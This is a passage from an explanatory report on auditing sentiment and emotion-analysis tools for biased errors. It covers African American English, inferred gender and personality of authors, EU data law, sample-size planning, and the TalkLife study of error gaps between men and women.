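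Disgust is different again, because the in-group saw less of it in dialect-heavy tweets than the outsiders did, so more of the tools' disgust labels count as false. This gap would probably have been smaller with outside annotators. Whether the gap is an artefact depends entirely on whose reading one accepts, and there is a strong case for accepting the in-group's when the aim is to measure opinion.

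The dialect-heavy tweets also had fewer annotators. Two in-group annotators labelled 76% of them and one labelled the remaining 24%, while the other tweets had 3.4 annotators on average. The paper describes the rule for combining ratings in two ways. In one, an emotion counts as present if two annotators rate it "slight" or one rates it "strong". In the other, the most common rating is used, and a tie between "absent" and "strong" becomes "slight". Under the second rule, a single "strong" rating can be enough to mark an emotion as present when there are two annotators, but usually not when there are four. This again adds emotion to the labels of the dialect-heavy tweets, with the same consequences for joy and anger as before.

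Small panels also weaken the anger finding, because with only one or two readers, an oversight may go uncaught. If the in-group annotators overlooked real anger, some of SpanEmo's correct detections would count as false alarms. But for oversights to produce the whole gap, more than half of the dialect-heavy tweets labelled free of anger would have to be angry, which is unlikely given a kappa of 0.71. Sampling error can't explain the gap either. Even if only 100 of the 406 dialect-heavy tweets were free of anger, the margin of error on the 60% would be about 10 points.

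The false anger gap therefore holds up on these tweets and with these annotators, but it is less clear whether it holds elsewhere. Three people supplied all the in-group readings, and speakers of another age or from another city might have read some tweets differently. Four of the twelve annotators also co-wrote the paper and presumably knew what it was testing. The tweets are at least twelve years old, and slang changes quickly. A new audit could settle much of this by using recent posts, a larger in-group panel and the same annotators for both sets.

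### From tweets to neighbourhoods

Dorn and colleagues then ran five of the seven tools over all 2.7 million tweets and measured how much anger and joy each tool found in each neighbourhood, as a city official mapping the public mood might do. They compared the results with census data. Taking the median across the tools, predicted anger correlated at 0.27 with the African American share of the population and at −0.51 with the white share. For predicted joy, the correlations were −0.10 and 0.27 respectively.

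Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the correlations alone cannot distinguish anger that the tools detected wrongly from real differences between neighbourhoods. The correlation of 0.27 is modest and accounts for about 7% of the variation. Three of the five tools (a dictionary tool called NRC and small versions of Llama and DeepSeek) had agreed with the human annotators hardly better than chance. The researchers left out GPT-4o-mini and Latimer because they had run them on only 2,500 tweets.

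The labelled sample is the better reason for suspicion because it shows how error could produce such a pattern. If 30% of the tweets in one neighbourhood and 5% in another are dialect-heavy, and a fifth of the tweets in each are angry, SpanEmo's false alarms alone would make the first neighbourhood look 7 percentage points angrier. The map would then partly show where people speak African American English.

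### Other audits and newer models

*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) is consistent with the Los Angeles result. The study tested VADER, TextBlob, Flair and several detectors of toxic language on utterances with African American English expressions, drawn from YouTube, Twitter and two collections of spoken interviews. Most of the tools showed bias in most settings. The interviews make it less likely that the problem comes only from the spelling and habits of Twitter users.

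Researchers still use VADER on African American English. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compares human texts in the dialect with language models' imitations. VADER's average score was 0.135 for the human sentences and 0.260 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o may write a more cheerful version of the dialect than its speakers do, or VADER may score the human sentences too low if they contain more of the expressions it scores incorrectly. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

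The question of insider knowledge also arises outside the United States. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2026) study how language models interpret WhatsApp messages from youth groups in Nairobi who mix languages within a message. They treat sentiment as dependent on context and culture, and object to the assumption that each message has one fixed label.

Much less is known about the models that an analyst would choose today. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model in the Los Angeles audit, dates from 2024. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) covers far newer ones, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it tests dialect and emotion in separate tasks, so the results do not show whether the models misjudge emotion more often when the writer uses a dialect. *Rating the Raters* reports a close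 overall match between language models and people but does not break it down by dialect.

There seems to be no published measurement of how often these models and their successors falsely detect anger or miss joy in naturally occurring African American English. They may well do better, but a high overall score is not enough to show it, since GPT-4o-mini was far more accurate than SpanEmo and still had the larger ratio. A few hundred recent posts, labelled by several people who speak the dialect, would be enough to detect a gap as large as SpanEmo's.

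## Finding out who the authors are, including their personality

To compare a tool's errors on two groups, an analyst has to know which group each author belongs to, and most posts don't include that information. The analyst can look for authors who state their group, infer it from names, places or language, or train a model to predict it. All of these methods put some authors in the wrong group, which changes the measured error gap.

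### Assigning authors to groups

Self-report is usually the most accurate method. People give their age or gender in surveys, in profiles or in passing ("I'm 18 years old"). Smirnov and colleagues, for example, used the gender that members of TalkLife, a peer-support network, had stated. However, only some people volunteer this information, and they may write differently from those who don't.

An analyst can infer an author's sex by looking up their first name in a birth register and assigning the sex of most people who have it. This is reliable for Margaret, unreliable for Alex, which is common for both sexes, and impossible for a pseudonym. Surnames are a poor guide to race in the United States, where many Black and white families are called Johnson or Williams.

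An analyst who uses location gives each author the characteristics of the neighbourhood they posted from. Everyone who posts there gets the same label, including commuters, tourists and the minority of residents it doesn't fit.

Analysts can also label authors by their language. Dorn and colleagues, for example, used a dialect density score, which identifies writers of a dialect rather than members of an ethnic group. This label is better if the tool misreads the dialect itself, but the analyst can't then report the result as a gap between Black and white authors.

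Finally, researchers can train a model on authors whose group is known and use it to predict the group of everyone else. This covers anyone who has written enough, but the model uses the same words that the sentiment tool scores, so their errors may be correlated.

### How wrong labels change the measured gap

Suppose two groups of equal size write the same number of negative posts. The tool misses 30% of group A's and 20% of group B's, a gap of 10 percentage points. The analyst mistakenly assigns 10% of each group's authors to the other group.

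- Posts labelled A: 0.90 × 30% + 0.10 × 20% = 29%
- Posts labelled B: 0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 30% = 21%

The measured gap is 8 points. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of "A" labels that are wrong − share of "B" labels that are wrong)

The shares in this formula are the proportions of each labelled group that are mislabelled, and they can be far higher than the rate at which the analyst mislabels people. If group A makes up a tenth of the authors and the analyst mislabels 10% of each group, half of the authors labelled A really belong to B, and the 10-point gap appears as 4.9 points. Location labels can shrink the measured gap in a similar way. An analyst who labels everyone in a neighbourhood that is 70% A as "A" and everyone in one that is 20% A as "B" will measure a gap of 5 points.

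The formula assumes that the tool is about as accurate on mislabelled authors as on the rest of their true group. If it isn't, wrong labels can exaggerate a gap instead of hiding it. Suppose the tool misses 30% of the negative feeling in terse posts and 20% in effusive ones, and that 90% of men and 10% of women write tersely, while the rest write effusively. The true miss rates are 29% for men and 21% for women, a gap of 8 points. A classifier that labels every terse writer a man and every effusive writer a woman mislabels 10% of each sex, and an analyst who uses its labels measures miss rates of 30% for men and 20% for women, a gap of 10 points.

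### Label errors in PANDORA

*PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) made it possible to see which authors a classifier mislabels. Its dataset, PANDORA, contains 17.6 million comments by 10,288 Reddit users. Many Reddit users attach a short self-description, called a flair, to their username, and the researchers read these by hand for age, gender and location. They also searched the comments for statements such as "I'm female". They obtained a gender for 3,084 users (30%) and an age for 2,324.

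They then trained a gender classifier on a separate set of 24,954 Reddit users, whose flairs contained "/f/" or "/m/", and tested it on the PANDORA users whose gender they knew. It was right for 89.3% of users, but it misclassified 14.4% of the women and only 8.1% of the men. Because PANDORA has more men than women, about 11% of the users labelled as women were men, and about 11% of those labelled as men were women. If the mislabelled users were typical of their sex, a true gap of 10 points between a sentiment tool's error rates for men and women would appear as 7.8 points. Most analysts would do worse, because this classifier learned from more than a thousand comments per user on average, while a political dataset may contain one tweet from each person.

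The mislabelled users tended to differ in personality from correctly labelled users of the same gender. Many Reddit users post their result on the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), a popular personality test whose types include "thinking" and "feeling". Thinking types made up 61% of the men whom the classifier labelled correctly, but 29% of the men mislabelled as women. For women the pattern was reversed, with thinking types making up 47% of those labelled correctly and 64% of those mislabelled as men.

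The classifier also made more errors on men who were more extraverted. On a standard extraversion scale, the misclassified men averaged the 50th percentile and the others the 37th. This result is much less secure than the one about thinking and feeling. The researchers had extraversion scores for only 367 men, and about 30 of them would have been misclassified at the average rate. They also tested some twenty such differences. MBTI types were available for far more men, and in that group the misclassified men were more often introverts (82% against 76%), though the difference was not statistically significant.

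If a sentiment tool is also more accurate on feeling-type men than on other men, using predicted gender will exaggerate its error gap, as in the example of terse and effusive writers. If it is less accurate on them, the gap will look smaller than the formula predicts. An analyst can check which is happening by collecting the true gender of a few hundred authors and comparing the tool's errors on those the classifier labeled correctly with its errors on those it mislabeled.

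### Privacy and the law

Labeling authors better requires learning more about people who never asked to be studied. Gjurković and colleagues worked without individual consent, under an ethics code that allows this for archival research with little risk to its subjects. A review board approved the study, and the researchers remove users' content on request. Predicting traits can be more intrusive than collecting self-reports, because it also labels people who chose not to disclose those traits.

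The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally forbids processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health, unless an exception applies. Age, sex and personality scores as such are personal data but not special categories. A dialect score that an analyst uses to infer ethnicity probably falls under the stricter rule. This rule complicates bias checks, because a company can hardly measure an error gap between ethnic groups without data on ethnicity.

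Amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 make such checks easier, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an overview from IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. Under the new Article 4a, as described in the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers of high-risk AI systems may exceptionally process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice. They must limit the reuse of the data, keep it secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article also lets companies that provide or use other AI systems process such data, and this provision is more likely to apply to a sentiment tool. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for such processing to remain strictly necessary and narrowly defined, the National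 Law Review reports.

Article 4a covers the bias check but not the opinion study, which needs its own legal basis because posts about a tax plan can reveal political opinions. The rules may change again. In October 2026, EU governments agreed a position on a separate package that would loosen data protection law, according to the German news site netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage, but it is not yet law. The safest course for an analyst is to recruit volunteers who consent to the check, work out the error rates and keep only the totals for each group.

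### Personality and tone

Personality is harder to establish than gender or age, and it can't be read from a profile picture. The standard model of personality is the Big Five. As Fang, Giachanou and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Text-based Personality Computing*, psychologists collected words that describe people, such as "warm" and "curious", asked participants how well each word fitted them, and looked for words whose ratings rose and fell together. They found five broad traits: openness (an interest in art and ideas), conscientiousness (orderliness and self-discipline), extraversion (outgoingness), agreeableness (concern for social harmony) and neuroticism (a tendency to experience distress). Each person gets a score on every trait instead of being assigned a type. Fang and colleagues recommend the Big Five over the MBTI, which has much weaker empirical support.

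Personality traits correlate weakly with emotional wording. Among 430 PANDORA users whose gender, age and Big Five scores were known, more agreeable people used more of LIWC's positive emotion words (a correlation of 0.20) and fewer of its negative ones (−0.13). The larger correlation accounts for 4% of the variation between users. In *Personality Predictive Lexical Cues and Their Correlations*, He and de Melo (2021) looked for the words that best separate MBTI types across several collections of online text. The words typical of extraverts included "lol", "haha" and "surprise".

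These differences in wording are not errors, since agreeable people may really express more positive feeling. The trouble starts when an analyst takes a habitual tone for an opinion. Suppose a tool scores posts from −1 to 1. Rosa's posts average 0.6 on other subjects and 0.3 on the tax plan. Karl, who complains about everything, averages −0.4 on other subjects and −0.1 on the plan. Going by the scores for the plan alone, Rosa supports it and Karl opposes it. But Rosa is less cheerful than usual when she writes about it, and Karl is less gloomy. (That doesn't settle what either of them thinks. Rosa may like most things, the tax plan included.)

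A tool could also misclassify the sentiment of people who write in a certain style. If extraverts write "lol" more often, even in annoyed posts such as "lol, another tax plan", a dictionary tool that counts the word as positive may misclassify their posts more often than other people's. Testing this plausible hypothesis requires knowing both who is extraverted and what they felt.

### When a model predicts the traits

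Questionnaires are slow and expensive, so many researchers predict personality from text, with poor accuracy. Scores from the best models of Gjurković and colleagues correlated with users' reported Big Five scores at between 0.25 and 0.39, depending on the trait. Gjurković's later doctoral thesis, *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025), gives a similar range of 0.2 to 0.4 for personality, compared with correlations of up to 0.7 for age and an accuracy of over 90% for gender.

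Correlations of this size make predicted traits almost useless for finding an error gap. Suppose an analyst splits authors into a more neurotic half and a less neurotic half, using predicted scores that correlate at 0.3 with the true ones. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 40% of the authors end up in the wrong half. By the formula for wrong labels, a true gap of 10 points between the halves then shrinks to 1.9 points, and detecting it takes about 27 times as many posts as detecting the full gap.

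Age and gender also make it harder to infer personality from text. Gjurković points out that young people use more slang and shorter sentences, which a model may misclassify as signs of impulsiveness or low conscientiousness, and that it may misclassify women's more emotional vocabulary as a sign of agreeableness or neuroticism. An apparent difference in error rates between personalities could therefore be a difference between age groups or genders.

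Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How Users' Personality Traits Predict Sentiment Tendencies of User‐Generated Content*, studied personality and sentiment in 18,686 tweets by 1,215 users, or about 15 tweets each. They trained models to identify traits and sentiment, then used a method that codes each trait as present or absent and searches for combinations that occur with a given sentiment. No single trait was necessary for either tendency, and several combinations of traits led to the same tendency.

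Both the personality scores and the sentiment labels were predicted from text. Someone who often writes "love" and "thanks" may get a high agreeableness score from one model and a positive label from the other, because both models rely on those words. The two outputs would then be related even if agreeable people felt no better than anyone else. The personality model was also trained on essays, which people write quite differently from tweets. The study therefore gives weak evidence about how personality affects sentiment, and it did not measure whether the sentiment labels were more often wrong for some personalities.

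### A test of mental-health detectors

In *Personality Traits and Demographics Analysis in Online Mental Health Discourse*, Aragón, Fernandez-Pichel and Losada examined systems that other researchers entered in eRisk, a series of competitions to spot early signs of anorexia, self-harm and gambling problems in Reddit users' posts. They predicted the users' personality, gender and age with models trained on PANDORA. They then used the predicted traits to compare people who had a disorder with people who didn't, and found higher neuroticism and lower conscientiousness in most of the affected groups. But they reported the detectors' accuracy only by predicted gender and age, so their results do not show whether detection is worse for, say, introverts.

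The detectors scored higher on women with anorexia or a history of self-harm and on men with gambling problems, and generally scored higher on younger users than on older ones. These are F1 scores, which combine finding true cases with avoiding false alarms. They can differ between groups even when a detector finds the same share of cases in each. Suppose a detector finds 80% of 100 affected women and 80% of 30 affected men, and raises 40 false alarms among healthy users. If all 40 count against each group, F1 is 0.73 for the women and 0.51 for the men. This could explain the sex differences, since the sex with the higher score was also the larger group in all three conditions, but it is unclear from the paper how false alarms were counted.

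The predicted genders are another weak point. If the classifier associates talk about dieting with women, it will tend to label men with typical symptoms as women, and the users it labels as men will be those whose posts show fewer signs of anorexia. Aragón and colleagues had two people check some of the predictions, and they agreed with 80–100% of them, but these were only the easy cases, where the classifier was most confident.

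### Readers have personalities too

The personalities of the people who supply the reference labels can also affect those labels. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-E²*, gave 36 people personality questionnaires and asked them how they would feel when reading each of 3,111 news items, social media posts and accounts of everyday life. The participants chose from six emotions and "neutral", which produced about 112,000 labels.

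The researchers sorted the participants into six clusters by their Big Five scores. Within each cluster, the most common emotion for a text received between 49% and 61% of the votes on average, and agreement with people outside the cluster was 8 to 26 points lower. Agreement remained higher within clusters when the researchers changed the number of clusters and the method of forming them. They conclude that much of the disagreement between readers corresponds to differences in personality.

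This is probably true to some degree, but the figures probably overstate it. The clusters had between 3 and 11 members, and the most common answer among three people always has at least a third of the votes, even if they all disagree. The researchers equalised the numbers when comparing insiders with outsiders, which should help. Still, the cluster of 3 had the highest internal agreement and the cluster of 11 the lowest, as one would expect if cluster size affected the figures. All the participants were university-educated and aged 18 to 25.

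The paper also reports that readers reacted negatively to 82% of the social media posts whose writers were neutral. However, a classifier inferred the writers' emotions, so some of that difference may be due to classifier error.

In *Capturing Human Perspectives in NLP*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Kanclerz and colleagues found a related pattern among 40 annotators who rated their reactions to 1,000 Polish internet comments. They measured how far each person's ratings differed from the average for the same text. Agreeableness and conscientiousness were associated with these differences for positive emotions such as joy and delight.

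Both studies asked readers for their own reactions, which can differ from what they think the author felt. Someone may read a gloating post, recognise the author's joy and feel disgust. If annotators confuse the two, their personalities will affect the reference labels. That could make a tool look better or worse overall, but it need not create an error gap between groups of authors if the same annotators label both groups' posts.

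### How much direct evidence there is

No published study appears to have measured how often sentiment tools err for authors with different personalities, using questionnaire scores for the traits and a reference label for the feeling. The claim that these tools are biased by personality is therefore a hypothesis.

*Sentiment analysis and PANAS* (Aquili and Lim, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Aquili and Lim put 95 people into a happy or a sad mood and compared two measures of feeling before and after: a standard questionnaire about current emotions, the PANAS, and the sentiment score of a short text that each participant wrote. Both measures reflected the change in mood. But at the start of the experiment, personality traits were more clearly associated with questionnaire answers than with sentiment scores.

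The sentiment tool may have missed feelings that go with certain traits, which would be an error gap. Or the participants may not have expressed those feelings in a few lines of text, so the tool had nothing to find. Some people may also choose high numbers on any questionnaire, which would make the trait scores correlate with the PANAS even if emotion played no part. The study did not measure how often the sentiment scores were wrong, so it can't separate these explanations.

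Some developers have designed tools that take the author's personality into account, as in *An Effective Personality-Based Model for Short Text Sentiment Classification*. Even if this makes a classifier more accurate, it would not show that ordinary tools err more for some personalities than for others, because knowing the author's personality could improve accuracy equally for everyone.

### A study that would test it

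In a direct test, volunteers would complete a validated Big Five questionnaire, share recent posts and label each one with the feeling they had meant to express. For political posts, they would also say whether they supported or opposed the policy. The researchers would then run several sentiment tools on the posts and compare detection and false alarm rates between, for example, the third of authors with the highest neuroticism scores and the third with the lowest.

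A few hundred volunteers would be enough for this. If the detection rates are 80% and 70%, measuring the gap to within 5 percentage points takes about 570 negative posts from each group, assuming the posts are independent. Posts by the same person are not independent, because a tool that misclassifies someone's humour once will probably do so again. With 20 negative posts from each author and a correlation of 0.1 between the tool's errors on them, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, to about 1,650. That means 83 authors in each group, or about 250 volunteers in total if the middle third is left out of the comparison.

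To separate the effect of personality from those of sex and age, researchers would have to compare people of the same sex and similar age. Women in PANDORA scored higher than men on agreeableness (an average percentile of 44 versus 39) and neuroticism (52 versus 47), so a tool that is less accurate on men's writing could seem to be less accurate on disagreeable people's writing.

Outside readers should label the same posts as the authors, since anxious people may judge their own posts more harshly than others do. If the tool misses more of the anxious authors' negative posts than of other authors' by both sets of labels, the tool is probably at fault. If the difference appears only with the authors' own labels, the anxious authors may have felt more than they expressed in their posts.

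Finally, the researchers would compare each author's posts about a policy with that author's usual tone on unrelated subjects. If Rosa and the tool both label most of her posts positive, she is a cheerful writer and the tool is scoring her correctly. If the tool labels her posts positive but she labels many of them neutral or annoyed, it is scoring her style incorrectly and will probably do the same when she writes about the tax plan.

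## Comparing error rates on men's and women's posts

Gaps in sentiment tools' error rates are much better documented between men and women than between personalities, and anyone who compares the sexes with such a tool needs an audit of it. *Expressions of Sentiments During Code Reviews* (2018) compared the tone of male and female programmers' comments on other people's code. The researchers checked the genders and found only one mistake among 200 developers classified as men. But their sentiment tool mislabelled about 13% of comments, and they acknowledged that this could have altered their results if the errors were more common in one sex's comments.

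### Planning an audit

An auditor who tries ten tools on a dozen emotions is likely to find some comparison that appears to show bias. The usual safeguard is pre-registration, which means publishing a dated plan in advance that states which gap the auditor will look for, which errors will count and how strong the evidence must be.

The auditor then samples each group separately. If women write a tenth of the posts on a forum, a random sample of 580 posts contains only about 58 by women, while sampling by group can provide 290 from each sex. Each post should come from a different author. If the audit is meant to judge a particular opinion figure, the auditor should draw the posts at random from those used to calculate it, so that the subjects and dates match.

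The same annotators should label both groups' posts. Telling them who wrote a post doesn't seem to help much. In *Less Is More?*, Weber, Greschner and Klinger (2026) had 500 annotators label the emotion in 250 texts and showed some of them the writer's demographic details. Those who saw the details agreed no better with one another or with the correct label, except on texts where it was unclear whether the emotion was positive or negative.

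Misses and false alarms should be counted separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide differences between men and women that offset each other. Suppose a tool analyzes 1,000 posts by men and 1,000 by women, and 400 in each group are negative. It misses 120 of the men's negative posts and wrongly labels 30 of their other posts as negative. For women, it misses 80 and wrongly labels 70. The tool is 85% accurate for both groups, but it labels 31% of the men's posts and 39% of the women's as negative.

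Finally, the auditor has to allow for the number of tests. If no gap exists, 16 independent tests with a 5% threshold still have a 56% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to about 0.3%.

### How many posts to label

Auditors usually want 80% power, meaning that if a gap of a given size exists, the audit has an 80% chance of finding it. At the 5% level, the number of posts needed from each group is about

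7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. To tell 20% from 30%, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 posts per group. Telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,090, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. A Bonferroni correction for 16 tests raises the 290 to about 530.

Only posts that truly express the feeling count toward the miss rate. If 40% of posts are negative, annotators have to read about 725 from each group to find 290 negative ones, and they can use the other 435 to measure false alarms. If 5% are negative, they have to read about 5,800 from each group.

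### The TalkLife study

Smirnov and colleagues avoided this work by using posts that the writers had labelled themselves. On TalkLife, users attach a mood tag to each post, such as "lonely" or "excited", and can state their gender in their profile. The researchers obtained 6.6 million posts from August 2011 to January 2019. They picked 16 of the 64 tags and grouped them into five emotions (sadness, anger, fear, affection and happiness), then into negative and positive. After they removed very short and very long posts, 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 men and women remained.

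The pre-registered plan set out two competing hypotheses. Errors might be higher for women, because machine learning often works worse on women's data, which tends to be scarcer, and because annotators may apply stereotypes about how women write. Or errors might be higher for men, because women tend to express emotion more openly and men report more difficulty describing their feelings.

The comparison uses two kinds of error. A valence error is a reversal, such as a positive label on a post tagged "sad". A salience error is a neutral label on a post whose tag is positive or negative. Each rate excludes posts with the other kind of error. If a tool labels 100 negative posts as 60 negative, 10 positive and 30 neutral, the valence error is 10 out of 70 (14%), the salience error is 30 out of 90 (33%) and the total error is 40%. A tool that labels unclear posts neutral can therefore have a low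 valence error and still miss many positive and negative posts.

The plan covered three dictionary tools (VADER, LIWC and NRC) and six trained classifiers, including a RoBERTa model for tweets. Valence errors were significantly higher for men in most comparisons and never significantly higher for women.

| Comparison | Tests | Threshold for *P* | Significantly higher for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative sentiment | 18 | 0.001 | 18 |
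| Five emotions | 45 | 0.0002 | 43 |
| Sixteen mood tags | 144 | 0.0000625 | 115 |

Chance does not plausibly explain these gaps. If there were no gaps, we would expect about 0.04 false positives across all 207 tests with thresholds this strict. However, the three rows divide the same posts in different ways, so they are not independent confirmations.

The gap was wider for salience errors, which the researchers could compute only for tools with a neutral label. NRC was the one apparent exception. It seemed to make more salience errors on women's negative posts, but the difference did not reach the planned threshold.

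The significance tests treated every post as independent, although the average user wrote about 12 of them. If the tool's errors on posts by the same person correlate at 0.1, the effective sample is roughly half as large, and smaller still if some users post far more than others. Some of the 115 mood results might then no longer be significant. But this would not explain why the significant differences are all in the same direction.

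Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a gap in a sample this large. With 400,000 posts from each sex and error rates near 20%, a gap of 0.4 points would usually pass the threshold of 0.001. An analyst has to know how the gap affects a result to judge whether it matters.

### The bias attribution factor

Studies of online emotion often report relative changes. If 30% of one group's posts are negative and 20% of another's are, they describe the first group as "50% more negative". Smirnov and colleagues calculated how much of such a difference errors alone could produce.

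Suppose the same share *f* of men's and women's posts expresses a feeling. The tool misses a share *e* of these posts when women write them and *e* + Δ when men do. It therefore finds the feeling in *f*(1 − *e*) of women's posts and *f*(1 − *e* − Δ) of men's. Dividing the first by the second cancels *f*, and subtracting 1 gives the relative difference:

bias attribution factor = (1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* − Δ) − 1

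If *e* is 20% and Δ is 5 points, the factor is 0.80/0.75 − 1, or 6.7%. With a true share of 40%, the tool would report 32% for women and 30% for men.

The factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of tool and mood tag, and reached as high as 50%. If a tool misses 20% of women's posts, a factor of 10% means a gap of about 7 points, and a factor of 50% means a gap of about 27 points.

Averaged across the tools, the gap between error rates on men's and women's posts was largest for posts tagged "excited" (23.7%), "furious" (16.6%) and "lonely" (15.5%), and smallest for "angry" (5.3%), "frustrated" (4.1%) and "annoyed" (3.8%). If the same pattern holds in political posts, counts of annoyed posts are safer to compare between the sexes than counts of anxious posts, for which the gap was 12.4%. "Furious" ranks oddly far from the other anger tags, so the order of individual tags may not carry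 over to other data.

The factor describes the extreme case in which one sample is all women and the other all men. Mixed samples differ much less. Smirnov and colleagues mention, for comparison, a 20% rise in anxiety on social media after the election of a prime minister in Spain. If men's share of the posts fell from 55% to 33%, the largest shift Diaz and colleagues saw in 2012, reported anxiety would rise by only 2.6% with the average factor for "anxious", far too little to explain a 20% rise.

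The formula also leaves out false alarms, which the study could not measure because all the posts had an emotional tag. If false alarms are equally common for both sexes, they shrink the relative difference. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the tool in the example would report 38% and 36%, a relative difference of 5.6% instead of 6.7%. If only 5% of posts expressed the feeling, the relative difference would be 1.9%. But if false alarms are more common for one sex, the observed-share formula could give a larger difference than the factor, or a difference in the opposite direction.

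### Ratio or difference

Smirnov and colleagues plotted the gap as men's error rate minus women's, divided by women's. This ratio can rank tools in the opposite order from the simple difference between the two rates.

| | Women's miss rate | Men's miss rate | Ratio | Difference | Bias attribution factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 2% | 4% | 2.0 | 2 points | 2.1% |
| Tool B | 20% | 25% | 1.25 | 5 points | 6.7% |
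| Tool C | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 10 points | 25% |

Tool A has the highest ratio of miss rates but distorts a comparison least. When an opinion figure is in percentage points, the auditor should report the difference in miss rates, because that difference multiplied by the true share gives the false gap in the figure. For a relative claim, such as "women are 10% more negative", the right measure is the bias attribution factor, which comes from the ratio of the detection rates. That ratio can be close to 1 even when the ratio of the miss rates is large.

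The ratio of the miss rates is useful when each error harms someone. If a support service uses the tool to spot people in distress, a ratio of 2 means the tool misses distressed men at twice the rate of distressed women, which is worth knowing even if both rates are low. If an auditor publishes both error rates, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

### Human readers

Men's feelings may be harder for anyone to read, or the tools may have learned the gap from annotators who misread men. To see whether people make the same errors, Smirnov and colleagues used enISEAR, a dataset of 1,001 short English descriptions of emotional events, 423 written by men and 578 by women. For *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019) asked online workers in Britain and Ireland to complete a sentence such as "I felt joy when"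 for one of seven emotions. They then hid the emotion word and had five other people choose which emotion the writer had most likely felt.

Readers mislabeled men's descriptions 27.8% of the time and women's 23.6% of the time. The reported *P*-value of 0.001 overstates the evidence because it was calculated as if all 5,005 labels were independent, but five people who read the same confusing sentence tend to make the same mistake. Counting one majority label per description gives error rates of 23.4% for men and 18.2% for women, with a *P*-value of 0.047. The margin of error on this 5.2-point gap is about ±5.1 points, so the interval barely excludes zero. An audit would need about 950 descriptions from each sex to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size.

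Differences in which emotions men and women wrote about do not explain the gap. Readers had the most trouble with shame and disgust, and these made up a slightly larger share of women's descriptions than of men's. If men and women had been equally easy to read on each emotion, the women's error rate would have been about 0.8 points higher than the men's.

However, this task differed from sorting posts into positive and negative. Six of the seven emotions are unpleasant, and many errors were confusions between them, such as reading shame as guilt, which would not change a sentiment count. Readers recognised joy, the only pleasant emotion, in 99% of the labels. The enISEAR results therefore give little evidence that people mistake men's good moods for bad ones or the reverse.

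Mislabelled training examples also do not fully explain the tools' errors, because VADER showed the gap too, and it does not learn from labelled posts. If men use fewer strongly emotional words, a dictionary tool like VADER will miss more of their feelings even if annotators read men's posts correctly.

Stereotypes may also contribute. Weber and colleagues found that annotators identified an emotion more accurately when it matched a gender stereotype. If people expect men to be angry, this could explain the small gaps for "angry" and "annoyed" on TalkLife, but not the large gap for "furious".

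### Does the mood appear in the text?

A TalkLife user may tag a post "sad" and write only "anyone awake?". A tool that labels this post neutral is correct about the words, but the study counts the label as an error. The tag may even encourage such posts, since users who have already shown their mood have less need to describe it. Without the tag, the same user might have written "feeling low, anyone awake?".

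Other research confirms that writers' labels often differ from readers' labels. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had other people and language models label the same posts. Agreement with the writers ranged from none to moderate, with kappas between 0 and 0.45 depending on the emotion. One writer labelled a post introducing a pet dove with love, excitement and optimism, which the words barely show. Other writers chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language.

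Readers also tend to agree with one another more than with the writer. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger collected 7,200 posts with pictures from 1,101 people, who named the emotion they had expressed in each. Three readers judged each of 1,440 posts. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, individual readers scored 0.47 with the writers and 0.57 with one another. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) describes a similar pattern on Vent, another app where users tag their own posts. A trained model scored 35.9% higher against readers' labels than against the writers' tags.

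Some of the TalkLife errors are therefore probably on posts that no reader could have judged correctly. Such posts raise the error rates, but they create a gap between men and women only if men's moods are less visible in their posts. This may well be the case, and the wider gap in salience errors fits with men leaving out their feelings more often. Missing emotion is a less likely explanation for valence errors, because a tool with a neutral label should use it for a bland post. It could still explain errors by tools that have to choose between positive and negative, and errors on posts such as "thanks for all the love tonight" by someone who is sad.

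Whether these cases count as errors depends on what the analyst wants to know. An estimate of how many men feel sad will be too low whether the tool missed the sadness or the men didn't write about it, but an estimate of how many men's posts express sadness may be correct. Better training can't help the tool detect a feeling that isn't in the text. Outside readers could label a few thousand TalkLife posts by each sex according to what the words express. Using those labels as the reference would show how much of the gap remains.

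### Reviews and other platforms

TalkLife exists for sharing emotional experiences, so its users may write differently from people who argue about taxes, and the newest posts are almost eight years old. Evidence from another setting is therefore useful. *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018) used TripAdvisor reviews of English hotels and restaurants by UK residents, with the reviewer's own star rating as the reference label. Like the TalkLife labels, these ratings come from the writers, but reviewers usually try to explain their ratings, so their feelings are more likely to be in the text.

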